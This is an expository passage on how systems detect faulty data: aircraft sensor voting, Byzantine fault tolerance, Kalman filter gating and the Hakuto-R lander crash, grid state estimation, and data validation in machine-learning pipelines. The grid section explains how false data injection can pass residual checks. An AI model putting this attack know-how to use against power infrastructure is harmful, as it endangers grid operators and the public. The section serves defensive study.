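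Statistically, this design was not very bad. The accident was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and the fault in the unit had occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of operation. One event in 28 million hours is about 4 per 100 million hours, which is within the certification limit for a "hazardous" failure, the class below "catastrophic". It is well above Airbus's own target of less than one per billion hours, though the true rate can't be estimated precisely from a single event. The ATSB also thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse, because neither function would have pushed the nose down when the aircraft was close to the ground.

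Airbus had missed the case in its safety assessment because it considered only single spikes and growing errors, and it concluded that no fault in one unit could defeat the algorithm. Airbus knew that spikes happened, but had seen very few on any one flight. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated, undetected spikes among the ways the unit could fail. Airbus told the investigators, correctly, that nobody could test every combination of inputs to a system this complex, but a plain median would have needed far fewer tests. Airbus had good reason to give up simpler voting, since two sensors could be wrong together, but the replacement could fail when one sensor was wrong twice.

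The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) describes the new algorithm, which still averages sensors 1 and 2 but does not use a remembered value. It checks each sensor for oscillation and ignores a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle keeps jumping.

### Sensors that fail together

Voting looks extremely reliable on paper if the sensors fail independently. Let each of three sensors be wrong with probability p = 0.001. A two-out-of-three vote fails when two or three of them are wrong:

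3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for one sensor. The actual probability is slightly lower, because the median is still correct when two wrong readings fall on opposite sides of the true value.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures are common-cause failures, which affect all three sensors at once and come from something such as ice, a bad production batch or a shared power supply. The probability of a common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The remaining independent failures add 3 × 0.00095², or about 2.7 in a million. The total is about 53 in a million, so the vote is 19 times as reliable as one sensor instead of 330 times.

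Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. With five, the rate of independent failures falls to about 0.01 in a million, but the rate of shared failures stays at 50 in a million. With three sensors, reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from 5 to 1 per cent lowers the total to about 13 in a million. Shared failures outnumber independent ones once their share exceeds roughly 3p, here 0.3 per cent, so shared causes matter more as the individual sensors get better. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the real share is hard to measure because such failures are rare.

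The calculation also assumes that all three sensors take part in the vote. The A330's flight computers did not warn the pilots when rejecting a unit for disagreeing with the others, so an aircraft could fly on with two sources while the crew believed it had three.

Ice was the common cause of the sensor failures on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, includes an analysis by Airbus. About eight minutes after take-off, at −35 °C, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze within a minute or so of each other, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. These were normal angles for that part of the climb, so the readings had no effect at first, even as they became out of date.

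The danger arose because the aircraft's stall protection acts above a limit on the angle of attack, and that limit falls as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675 the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the computers' figure of about 4.5 degrees for the angle of attack. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. He pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 ft a minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 ft, having lost about 4,000 ft.

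The computers rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, about a minute after the autopilot went off. This vote did not start the descent, although people often describe the incident as two bad sensors outvoting a good one. As long as the computers accept sensors 1 and 2, they calculate the angle from those two alone and use sensor 3 only as a check.

The check was bound to reject the correct sensor because, according to the BFU, it measured each sensor's distance from the mean of all three. If two sensors stick at 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5, the mean is 3.5, so the stuck sensors are 1 degree away from it and the correct one is 2 degrees away. When two sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the mean as either of them, so it crosses the threshold first.

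The false result then misled people. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3, and the pilots' handbook had no procedure for the situation. The airline's technicians sent a text message suggesting that the crew look at the three angles and, if necessary, switch off unit 3. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it on again. Throughout, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. After studying the angles, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2. This left the computers with only one accepted source, which disabled the protection. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt.

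The first official remedy, in December 2014, was an emergency procedure in which pilots who see the same symptoms switch off two of the three units. *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a later mandatory order from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on replacing angle-of-attack sensors, applies to the whole A318 to A321 family.

Maintenance can also cause several sensors to fail together. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a flight from Perpignan in southern France on which two angle-of-attack sensors contained water from a rinsing three days earlier. The water froze at about 32,000 ft and both sensors stopped moving, which again left the third sensor in the minority.

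Airbus had known since it designed the A320 that two sensors with similar errors could defeat the comparison. For the A330 and A340, it used failure data from the units' manufacturers to calculate that the chance of two units sending false angles together was less than one in a billion per flight hour. The two frozen pairs of sensors were on other aircraft types and outside the units, so they don't refute that figure. But they show how much such a figure depends on whether the people calculating it considered causes like ice and rinsing water.

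The best protection is to use sources with different weaknesses. Three thermometers above the same heater will all read high, while one by the door, from another maker, may not. An estimate calculated from other quantities can be an additional source, and it doesn't freeze when the sensor measuring the quantity directly does. If a thousand trading programs all read the same news feed, their agreement is no better evidence than the output of one.

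Storing copies of a value in different forms can help detect faults even within one computer's memory. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes software for the landing gear of the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of every critical value. If a particle altered one copy, the software restored it from the others. The software stored one of the three copies with all its binary digits inverted, so that a fault that set the whole area of memory to zero would make the copies disagree. Three ordinary copies would all show the same false zero.

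A design mistake can also be the common cause of several failures, because every copy of the equipment contains it. Flight 72 had three main flight computers. Computer 1 was in charge during the first dive and computer 2 during the second. Both ran the same algorithm, so switching computers gave no protection.

### When several computers must agree

A single controller needs 2f + 1 sources to tolerate f wrong ones, because the f + 1 correct sources then form a majority. It needs three sources to tolerate one wrong source and five to tolerate two. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote on corrupted rewards had the same requirement. The number rises when several computers must agree on a value and a faulty one can send different values to different computers.

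The computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that agreement then requires at least 3f + 1 participants. They later presented the problem as a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. Engineers now call such inconsistent behavior a Byzantine fault.

It is easiest to see why three computers cannot tolerate one such fault by following the messages. Computer A reads a sensor and sends the value to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. Consider two situations:

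- A is faulty. It sends 2 to B and 50 to C, and C truthfully tells B that it received 50.
- C is faulty. A sends 2 to both, but C tells B that it received 50.

B gets the same messages in both situations, so it must accept the same value in both. That value is 2, because in the second situation A is working and B ought to accept the value A sent. By the same argument, C must accept the 50 it received from A, so in the first situation the two working computers end up with different values.

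A fourth computer, D, solves this. B, C and D each pass on what A sent them to the other two, then take the median of the three values. If A is faulty, all three hold the same set of values and get the same median. If one of the others is faulty, the remaining two each have two true copies and one false one, so their median is the true value.

The bound applies only when several computers must agree on a value, so it doesn't cover three thermometers wired to one controller. It also assumes that a computer cannot prove what another one sent. If A has to sign its messages with a signature nobody can forge, B and C can compare the signed 2 with the signed 50 and detect that A is faulty, so three computers are enough to handle one fault.

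Computers that are working correctly can also disagree because they read a changing value at different moments. On Flight 72, each main flight computer had two halves that calculated the elevator position separately to check each other. According to the ATSB, the halves sampled the angle of attack at slightly different times. Because the spikes in the data were intermittent, the halves calculated different elevator positions, and the system recorded this as a fault in the computer. Computers 1 and 2 each lost control of the elevators in this way, and computer 3 dropped out twice. During the second dive, the aircraft changed to a mode with fewer automatic protections, although the false data had come from unit 1.

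## Comparing a reading with a prediction

A greenhouse controller with only one thermometer can still detect a stuck reading if it can predict the temperature. If it predicts 20 °C after an hour of heating, a reading of 18 °C suggests a fault. But someone may have left the door open, in which case 18 °C is the true temperature and the prediction is wrong.

Most vehicles that navigate by themselves check their sensors by comparing readings with predictions. Their software usually runs a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the vehicle's position from the last estimate and the measured motion, then corrects the prediction with the next sensor reading.

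### The innovation and the gate

The difference between the two numbers is the innovation:

innovation = measurement − prediction

Whether an innovation of 20 m is alarming depends on how accurate the measurement and the prediction usually are. The filter therefore keeps a variance P for its prediction, and the designer supplies a variance R for the sensor, where a variance is the square of the typical error. If the two errors are independent, the innovation has an expected variance of S = P + R. The filter rejects a reading when

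innovation² / S > threshold

Engineers call this test a gate. A threshold of 9 allows innovations up to three times their typical size. If the errors follow a bell curve, this gate rejects about one good reading in 370. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) gives the version for several readings at once, in which S is a matrix and the threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution.

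When the filter accepts a reading, it moves its estimate by P/S times the innovation. Suppose a drone uses a laser rangefinder to measure its height above the ground. The prediction is 100 m with a typical error of 3 m, and the rangefinder's typical error is 4 m, so S = 9 + 16 = 25. A reading of 108 m gives 8²/25 = 2.56. The filter accepts it and raises the estimate by 9/25 of 8 m, to 102.9 m. A reading of 140 m gives 40²/25 = 64, so the filter rejects it. Without a gate, that reading would have raised the estimate by 14.4 m.

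The reading of 140 m could have two very different causes:

| | Faulty sensor | Correct sensor, wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The rangefinder has stuck at 140 m | The drone has flown over the edge of a quarry 40 m deep, and its software assumes flat ground |
| True height above ground | 100 m | 140 m |
| Prediction | 100 m | 100 m |
| Reading | 140 m | 140 m |
| Innovation² / S | 64 | 64 |
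| Result | Rejected, and the estimate stays correct | Rejected, and the estimate is 40 m too low |

The gate uses only the prediction, the reading and S, which are the same in both columns, so it cannot separate the two cases. Raising the threshold would not help, because a threshold above 64 accepts both readings.

In the quarry, the next reading is also about 40 m from the prediction, so the filter rejects that one too. It is now discarding the only data that could correct its prediction, and it can keep rejecting a good sensor's readings indefinitely. A filter can also reject accurate readings because they arrive late. If the drone climbs at 10 m a second and a reading arrives two seconds late, the reading is 20 m too low, and this gate rejects it. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns of this problem, particularly with cameras, whose images take time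 to process.

In principle, P grows while the filter accepts no readings, so the gate widens until the sensor's readings pass again. This may take too long if P was too small at the start. Carpenter and D'Souza describe filters that start to reject measurements because P has become too small.

Routine health checks can hide the problem. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) notes that most of these checks use only innovations that have passed the gate, and proves that these vary less than S predicts, even when the filter and sensors work perfectly. With one sensor and a threshold of 4, for example, the accepted innovations have only about 77 per cent of the variance S. An engineer who reduced S to match would make the gate tighter still. It is safer to monitor the rejected readings as well.

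### Hakuto-R Mission 1

A gate of this general kind led to the loss of the lunar lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 on 26 April 2023. The Japanese company ispace had launched it the previous December, hoping to make the first private Moon landing. ispace published its analysis in *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023).

The lander began its descent from about 100 km. It calculated its altitude from its motion sensors and also measured it with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the two values had converged during the early part of the descent. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and the rangefinder correctly showed a sudden increase in altitude of that size. The software rejected altitude readings that were far from the lander's own estimate, so it classified the rangefinder as faulty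 and ignored its altitude data from then on.

The lander carried out the rest of the landing sequence almost perfectly. It was upright and had slowed to less than 1 m a second when its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 km. (ispace doesn't explain how a 3 km jump became a 5 km error. The motion sensors' errors may have accumulated once nothing corrected them.) The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m a second.

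Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said that ispace included the rejection function "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". That was a reasonable aim. Schiaparelli's designers made nearly the opposite choice, and their software kept using the radar after the radar disagreed with the motion sensor. In both cases the altimeter was right, and the lander crashed because the computer's own estimate was wrong.

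ispace's mistake was partly in its planning. The company first chose Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, then moved the landing to Atlas after completing the critical design review in February 2021. Ujiie told reporters that the change was meant to maximize the mission's benefit to ispace and its customers. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, ispace chose the final site only a month before launch. Most of the company's many simulations with real lunar terrain were for the plain, and it concluded that they did not adequately cover the ground along the new route. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace took the blame because it had set the requirements.

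On flat ground, a 3 km jump in measured altitude would almost certainly have meant a broken sensor. The rule that treated such a jump as a sensor fault became wrong when the landing site was moved, even though its code had not changed.

ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025, this time because of a real fault in the rangefinder. ispace (2025) found that valid measurements arrived too late for the lander to slow down enough, probably because the instrument had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Company officials said that the software changes made after the first crash had worked, SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reported. So the designers of Mission 1 were right to worry about the rangefinder, although a gate can do nothing about readings that don't arrive.

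### Letting a rejected sensor back in

The simplest remedy is to widen the prediction's uncertainty after repeated rejections. Suppose the drone's software doubles the typical error of its prediction each time it rejects a reading, from 3 m to 6, 12 and 24 m. If the rangefinder keeps reading 140 m, innovation²/S falls from 64 to 31, 10 and 2.7. The filter accepts the fourth reading, and its estimate jumps to about 139 m. This is correct if the drone is over the quarry. If the rangefinder is stuck, the estimate is now 39 m too high, and the gate has only delayed the error by three readings.

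A reply in *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a forum thread for users of the drone autopilot PX4, describes widening of this kind. Other designs limit how long the filter can reject a reading. *EKF Failsafe*, a manual page for another drone autopilot, ArduPilot, describes a filter that ignores a GPS position that disagrees strongly with its prediction, but resets to the GPS if the disagreement lasts about seven seconds. This is risky because the GPS may be wrong. *EKF3*, a user's report, describes a drone that had been navigating well by camera while GPS was unavailable. When GPS came back, it was wrong by roughly 300 m, and the filter appeared to move its estimate towards the false position.

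PX4 lets the operator choose which error to risk. Its automatic mode assumes that satellite positions are generally reliable, while its dead-reckoning mode avoids resetting to them as long as the drone has another source of position or speed. The difference matters when someone switches on satellite navigation in mid-flight and it disagrees strongly with the drone's estimate:

| Mode | Satellite position is correct | Satellite position is false |
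|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Resets to the correct position | Resets to the false position |
| Dead-reckoning | Rejects the correct position | Rejects the false position |

Each mode gets one case right. The better choice depends on which fault is more likely and on what each mistake would cost.

A filter can also limit the effect of a suspect reading instead of rejecting it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for some of its camera measurements by increasing the assumed sensor variance in proportion to how far the result exceeds the threshold. For the drone, R would rise from 16 to about 114, and the reading of 140 m would move the estimate by 2.9 m instead of 14.4 m. *NDKF* (2025), a design for sensor networks, allows either skipping the reading or multiplying R by a fixed factor. These methods prevent a complete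 lockout, but a persistent false reading will still pull the estimate away a few meters at a time. ArduPilot has a similar option and warns that it makes the drone more vulnerable to GPS errors.

None of these methods determines whether the sensor or the model is wrong. To do that, the software has to treat the two possibilities as rival explanations and look for something they predict differently. Suppose the drone descends by 10 m. A working rangefinder over the quarry should now read 130 m, while a stuck one will still read 140 m. Given the rangefinder's typical error of 4 m, a reading of 131 m is about 12 times as probable if the drone is over the quarry as it is if the rangefinder is stuck. PX4 uses a related test to detect an obstructed rangefinder, comparing changes in the measured distance with the drone's estimated vertical speed. It runs the test only when the drone is not moving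 sideways, because otherwise the ground below might rise or fall.

The test would not expose a rangefinder that always reads 40 m too high, because its readings would also fall by 10 m. A map might expose the error, and if it shows a quarry at this position, the software can use it to predict the jump. Hakuto-R's route crossed a crater rim that was already on maps of the Moon, so the designers could have included the drop in the lander's predictions.

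PX4 can also run several filters at once, each with a different combination of motion sensors and compasses, and select the one whose data agree best. This helps isolate a stuck or saturated sensor, but it would not help with an error caused by every filter assuming flat ground.

The remaining option is to use a third source that measures the quantity in dispute. A barometer cannot solve the drone's problem, because air pressure depends on height above sea level, which does not change when the drone crosses the edge of the quarry. A camera or a second rangefinder could. Neither of ispace's landers had a visual sensor for measuring distance to the surface, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, and the company plans to carry more landing sensors in future.

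People can also check readings against predictions. During the Apollo landings, as NASA described, the crew and flight controllers compared the radar altitude with the computer's estimate before letting the computer use it. If the difference exceeded a set boundary, they left the radar data out and called an abort rather than continue the descent on an estimate that disagreed with the radar. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend that operators be able to set each type of measurement to "accept", "inhibit" or "force", where "force" makes the filter use a reading that fails the gate. They also recommend a way to reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. According to NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020), the agency has never attributed a failure to such a filter, in a record that includes well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions. That is strong evidence that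 such filters can work well, though many of those flights had people who could overrule them.

### Residuals in an electricity grid

The prediction in these examples comes from earlier data. In an electricity grid, it can come from other readings taken at the same moment, because physical laws link them. A control center collects readings from meters across the grid and calculates the set of voltages and power flows that best fits them. A residual is the difference between a reading and the value this fit implies for it. If the residuals are too large, at least one reading is probably wrong.

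In a small example, one power line divides into two branches, A and B, with a meter on each branch and a third on the main line. If losses are ignored, the flow in the main line must equal the sum of the branch flows. Only the two branch flows are unknown, so one of the three readings is redundant.

| Situation | Meter A | Meter B | Main meter | Best fit for A, B and main | Sum of squared residuals |
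|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30, 50, 80 | 0 |
| Main meter 9 MW too high | 30 | 50 | 89 | 33, 53, 86 | 27 |
| Meter A and main meter both 10 MW too high | 40 | 50 | 90 | 40, 50, 90 | 0 |

In the second row, no pair of branch flows fits all three readings. The best fit leaves a residual of 3 MW at each meter, and the squares of these residuals sum to 27. If the meters' typical error is 1 MW, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent has a threshold of about 6.6, so 27 is clear evidence of a fault. But the three residuals are the same size, so they don't show which meter is wrong. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) distinguishes detecting bad data from identifying it. With more spare readings, a control center can often identify the bad meter by its large residual, discard its reading and repeat the calculation.

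The third row contains larger errors but passes perfectly, because its readings describe a state the grid could be in, with 40 MW flowing through branch A. The true flow is 30 MW.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this in general for a simplified, linear model of a grid. Let x be the unknown state and z the list of readings. A matrix H converts any state into the readings it should produce, which here means turning the flows (A, B) into (A, B, A + B). If the best estimate from z is x̂, the residual is z − Hx̂. Now add an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c is any false change in the state. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

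(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual does not change, however large c is. In the third row of the table, c is a false 10 MW on branch A.

Liu and colleagues were considering deliberate attacks, and tested the idea on standard model grids, the largest with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In every grid, an attacker who could choose the meters needed to alter only four to create some undetectable error. Four were enough because each part of a grid connects to only a few others, so a false change in one place affects few readings. The attacker must know the grid's layout and be able to change the readings, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

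Independent accidents are unlikely to produce wrong readings that agree with one another, but a common cause can. If a communications fault sends the control center hour-old readings from all three meters, they will agree because they were all correct an hour ago. A mistake that halves every reading would also pass the check, since 15 and 25 still add up to 40.

The linear model only approximates the more complicated equations of a real grid, but *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that false readings can pass under those equations too. The sets of readings that physical laws permit form a surface, and the residual measures the distance from it. False readings on or close enough to the surface can pass. The same limit applies to machine-learning detectors that learn the surface from past data and measure the distance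 to it. Xiao and Weng also built a program that generates such false readings from past measurements and the general form of the equations, without the details of the particular grid.

### Defences beyond the residual

One defence is to protect a set of meters whose readings are enough to determine the whole state. In the small example, protecting only the main meter is not enough, because an attacker can still add 10 MW to meter A and subtract 10 MW from meter B, giving 40, 40 and 80, which passes. If any two of the three meters are secure, a false reading from the third will disagree with them and fail the check.

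Extra instruments help for a similar reason. Without the main meter in the example, the two branch readings would always fit perfectly, and the residual would be zero even if one was wrong. Before 2009, engineers had already proposed placing phasor measurement units, which measure voltages and currents with precise timing, where a grid had no spare reading. Each added instrument gives another reading that an error must be consistent with to go undetected, unless a common cause affects that reading too.

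Researchers have also trained neural networks to look for attacks that pass the residual test, as in *PowerFDNet* (2022). Xiao and Weng's result is a reason to be cautious about any network that checks only whether readings are consistent with one another. A detector that also tracks changes over time has more information, because a sudden extra 10 MW on branch A stands out from the previous few minutes even when all three meters agree. But a factory switching on its machines can produce the same readings, and a control center that rejected them would be discarding accurate data, the same mistake as at the crater rim.

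## Checking data in machine-learning pipelines

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past examples. Companies use such models for decisions too frequent for people to make individually, such as which advertisement to show or how much stock to order. A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects the data, fits the model (known as training) and feeds it new cases. The data arrive in batches of thousands or millions of rows, so engineers can check patterns across a whole batch as well as individual values.

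### Two routes into a model

In an invented example, a supermarket's program orders fresh salads for a shop every day. Its model uses only the forecast temperature in °C:

salads = 10 × temperature − 100

The program orders 100 salads when the forecast is 20 °C and 200 when it is 30 °C. Then the weather service starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit. A forecast of 20 °C arrives as 68, the program orders 580 salads, and the shop throws away about 480 of them.

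The same error also reaches the model through its training data. Suppose the supermarket retrains the model on the past month, when every forecast was in Fahrenheit. The new formula is roughly

salads = 5.56 × temperature − 278

While the feed reports temperatures in Fahrenheit, the formula works well, giving 100 salads for an input of 68 (20 °C) and 200 for an input of 86 (30 °C). When the weather service repairs its feed, 20 °C arrives as 20 again, the formula gives −167, and the program orders nothing. Although the data are now correct, the model's results will be wrong until the supermarket retrains it on clean data.

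Before using a retrained model, companies normally test it on recent rows held out from training. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) points out that these rows probably contain the same corruption, so the bad model passes. The salad model would get a nearly perfect score because the test rows are in Fahrenheit too.

The model's own decisions can then make its training data worse. If the program orders no salads, the shop sells none, and the next round of training data shows no demand even on hot days. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), notes for a Stanford course, calls this a degenerate feedback loop. In its example, a music service ranks one song slightly above another, more people click on it because it comes first, and those clicks raise its ranking further.

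### Why the model still returns an answer

The salad formula works on 68 exactly as it works on 20, and more complicated models behave the same way. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, trained a model to predict which patients would have a fall, then subtracted 100 years from some of the ages. A program could make this mistake by reading a birth year of "26" as 2026 instead of 1926. An 83-year-old becomes −17, and the model still calculates a risk. It consists of decision trees, which branch on whether a value is above or below a cut-off, so it treats −17 like the age of a very young patient. It also accepts missing values, which it treats as a separate category.

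A wrong prediction looks like any other prediction, so it doesn't draw attention the way a crash or timeout does. Staff can notice the problem from actual outcomes if they arrive quickly, as when a navigation service learns how long a trip took as soon as it ends. But a bank that screens payments for fraud may wait one to three months for customers to dispute a charge, according to the Stanford notes, and until then a check on the data may be the only warning.

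### Schemas and rules learned from past data

Writing format rules by hand, as for the greenhouse thermometer, is too slow for a table with thousands of columns. In 2019 Eric Breck and colleagues at Google described a system that infers much of the schema from the data. It works roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose a past batch that they believe is good.
2. The system records each column's type, whether it may be empty, and loose limits on its values, for example that an age cannot be negative.
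3. It compares every new batch with this record and reports each difference.
4. An engineer decides whether the batch is wrong or the schema is too narrow, and corrects one or the other.

Amazon's Deequ adds rules about whole columns. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, call these "unit tests" for data, after the small automatic tests that programmers run on their code. Two of the basic measures are

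completeness = rows with a value / all rows

uniqueness = values that occur exactly once / distinct values

A column with the order numbers 17, 17, 23 and 31 has a completeness of 1 because no value is missing. Its uniqueness is 2/3 because two of its three distinct values occur only once. A rule that requires a uniqueness of 1 would fail and expose the duplicated order.

Their longer example is a log from a video-streaming service. The rules require that every row name a customer, that each viewing start before it ends, and that the log contain no more distinct titles than the service offers. Deequ warns if the number of new rows is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and reports an error if it is more than four. For another rule, Deequ trains a small model to predict the customer's country from the postcode and city, and warns if the model's precision drops below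 99 per cent. This is the same idea as a drone comparing its rangefinder reading with a predicted height, except that the prediction comes from other columns in the row.

Deequ can also suggest rules. Schelter and colleagues had it derive rules from a random tenth of each dataset, then tested them on the rest. Every rule held for a dataset of 50,000 Reddit comments, but two failed for one of 5,180 Twitter accounts. One of these allowed only ten languages, which covered 99.1 per cent of the remaining accounts but excluded rare languages such as Hungarian. The other required every account to have posted a different number of messages, because few accounts in the small sample had posted the same number.

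The language rule was wrong but useful, because it led Schelter and colleagues to discover that the column contained both "en-gb" and "en-GB". To address the other mistake, they added a model that predicts from a column's name whether its values should be unique. The model gave the message count a probability of 2 per cent, so Deequ dropped the uniqueness rule. But it gave the account's screen name only 1 per cent, even though screen names were unique.

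Text columns are especially hard to check with learned rules. For example, a list of previously seen values can't be used to check a column of dates, because every new day is a new value. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reported that the existing Google and Amazon approaches raised many false alarms on text columns, and proposed learning a pattern (such as four digits, a hyphen and two digits) from a large collection of other tables. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) instead learns how much each column normally varies from many earlier batches of the same table. In a test on 2,000 production pipelines, it did substantially better than a variety of commercial products.

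### Testing for a shift

A batch can satisfy every rule about single values and still differ greatly from earlier batches. Suppose the weather service fails one morning for 40 of the supermarket's 100 shops, and a program fills the gaps with 0 °C. The schema accepts the batch because no value is missing and 0 °C is a possible temperature. A shift test compares the distribution of that day's values with the usual one.

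| Forecast | Shops on a usual day | Shops today | Running total, usual | Running total, today | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 °C | 5 | 43 | 5 | 43 | 38 |
| 10 to 14 °C | 25 | 15 | 30 | 58 | 28 |
| 15 to 19 °C | 45 | 27 | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| 20 °C or more | 25 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest difference between the running totals, here 38 shops out of 100, or 0.38. If nothing has changed, chance produces a difference above the following threshold about one time in twenty:

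threshold = 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n and m are the numbers of rows in the two batches. With 100 rows in each, the threshold is 0.19, so the test raises an alarm.

With a million rows in each batch, the threshold falls to about 0.002, so the test flags a change of a fifth of a percentage point. A change that small is probably real but rarely matters. For batches of this size, it makes more sense to set a limit on the difference itself. The formula also assumes that the rows are independent. Temperatures in neighboring towns are correlated, so a modest change in the weather can trigger the alarm.

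The test also can't detect when a program assigns all 100 forecasts to the wrong shops, because the columns of the table don't change and the difference is zero.

It is harder to tell a broken feed from a genuine cold spell over 40 shops, which could produce exactly the same table. The drone over the quarry had the same problem with a single reading, whereas here it affects a whole column. An alarm is still useful when the data are right, because a model trained on the old conditions may no longer fit. The Stanford notes describe a company whose model for grocery demand worked well at first but within a year was overestimating demand for some items, which expired, and underestimating it for others. A company should retrain its model on the new data if conditions have changed, but not if the feed is broken, because the model would then learn from the errors.

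Engineers have good reason to suspect the data feed first, since the notes attribute a large share of apparent shifts to internal errors, such as pipeline bugs or missing values that a program filled in wrongly. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed outages from almost 15 years of running one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, and similarly found that most had little to do with machine learning.

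Second-hand accounts of the review's figures differ somewhat. The Stanford notes list 60 of 96 failures as not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 38 per cent that were. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, lists 30 per cent as inherent to machine learning and 40 per cent as inherent to distributed systems (many computers working together). In either account, the failures classed as "not machine learning" include a good many data errors. For example, some of the 60 failures in the notes involved a program joining data from several sources incorrectly. The review covers only outages that someone noticed, so it can't show how common silent failures were.

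### Too many alarms

Suppose the supermarket's table has 500 columns and a program runs the shift test on each every day. With a false-alarm rate of one in twenty, staff get about 25 false alarms a day when nothing is wrong. If one column is broken and the test has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 28 is genuine.

A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. To get only one false alarm every 20 days across all 500 columns, the false-alarm rate for each column has to be 1 in 10,000. For batches of 100 rows, this raises the threshold from 0.19 to about 0.31. The stricter test would still catch the failure at 40 shops. A failure at 25 shops would give a difference of 0.24, which only the original test would catch.

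Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, worked on recommender systems at Meta with more than 20,000 columns each. Checking every column daily with a test that has a one-in-twenty false alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day in each system. These pipelines already had schema checks, and corrupted data still got through. Engineers had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to keep adjusting its thresholds by hand.

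A false alarm stops the company from retraining the model, which soon goes out of date without retraining.

Shankar and colleagues identified several reasons for the excess alarms. Many tests compare today's data with yesterday's, or with an average of the past week, so they raise an alarm every weekend. Many columns also measure nearly the same thing, such as whether a user watched a video for one second, two seconds or five, so a single bug sets off alarms for all of them. Averaging over all columns has the opposite problem and can miss serious errors. One column that is 15 standard deviations from normal adds as much to the average as 15 columns that are each one standard deviation away, although the single column is much more alarming. One of their simpler methods worked very poorly until they set all the small deviations to zero.

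Their main method, GATE, takes these steps:

1. Summarize each column for each day with six statistics, including completeness, the mean and the number of distinct values.
2. Express each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its recent average.
3. Group columns that tend to move together, and average the deviations within each group.
4. Compare the day with the most similar earlier days, and raise an alarm if it is far from all of them.

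A Saturday can then match earlier Saturdays, and a bug in 300 related columns counts once.

Shankar and colleagues tested methods for checking data on two pipelines for about a month each. They counted a day's data as corrupted if the model's performance dropped the next day. They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90 per cent of the days with corrupted data, then measured its precision, the share of its alarms that were right. Their best method had 2.9 times the precision of an earlier method on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1.

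The gain on the first pipeline was measured on only about five to ten bad days, depending on how large a drop in clicks counted as bad. This definition is also loose, because it includes drops caused by people losing interest as well as by bad data. On the second pipeline, where about half the days were bad, the older method did slightly better on a measure that averages over all thresholds. GATE also needs at least a week of data before its alarms are informative.

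GATE helped with at least one real fault. Engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in a model's performance. Most of the model's more than 10,000 columns were unusual in some way, so checking them one by one was hopeless. Many columns in the group that GATE ranked as most unusual had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

Much of this work is still manual. In the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers said that running a finished model took more human effort than building one, and they described having staff on call and maintaining rules by hand. The researchers had expected running a model to take less effort.

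### Which errors get past which checks

Jung and colleagues ran the most informative recent comparison. They divided 1,000 hospital records into five parts, trained each check on four, and added errors to the fifth, one type at a time. The table shows how far some of the scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell when half the values in the affected columns were wrong.

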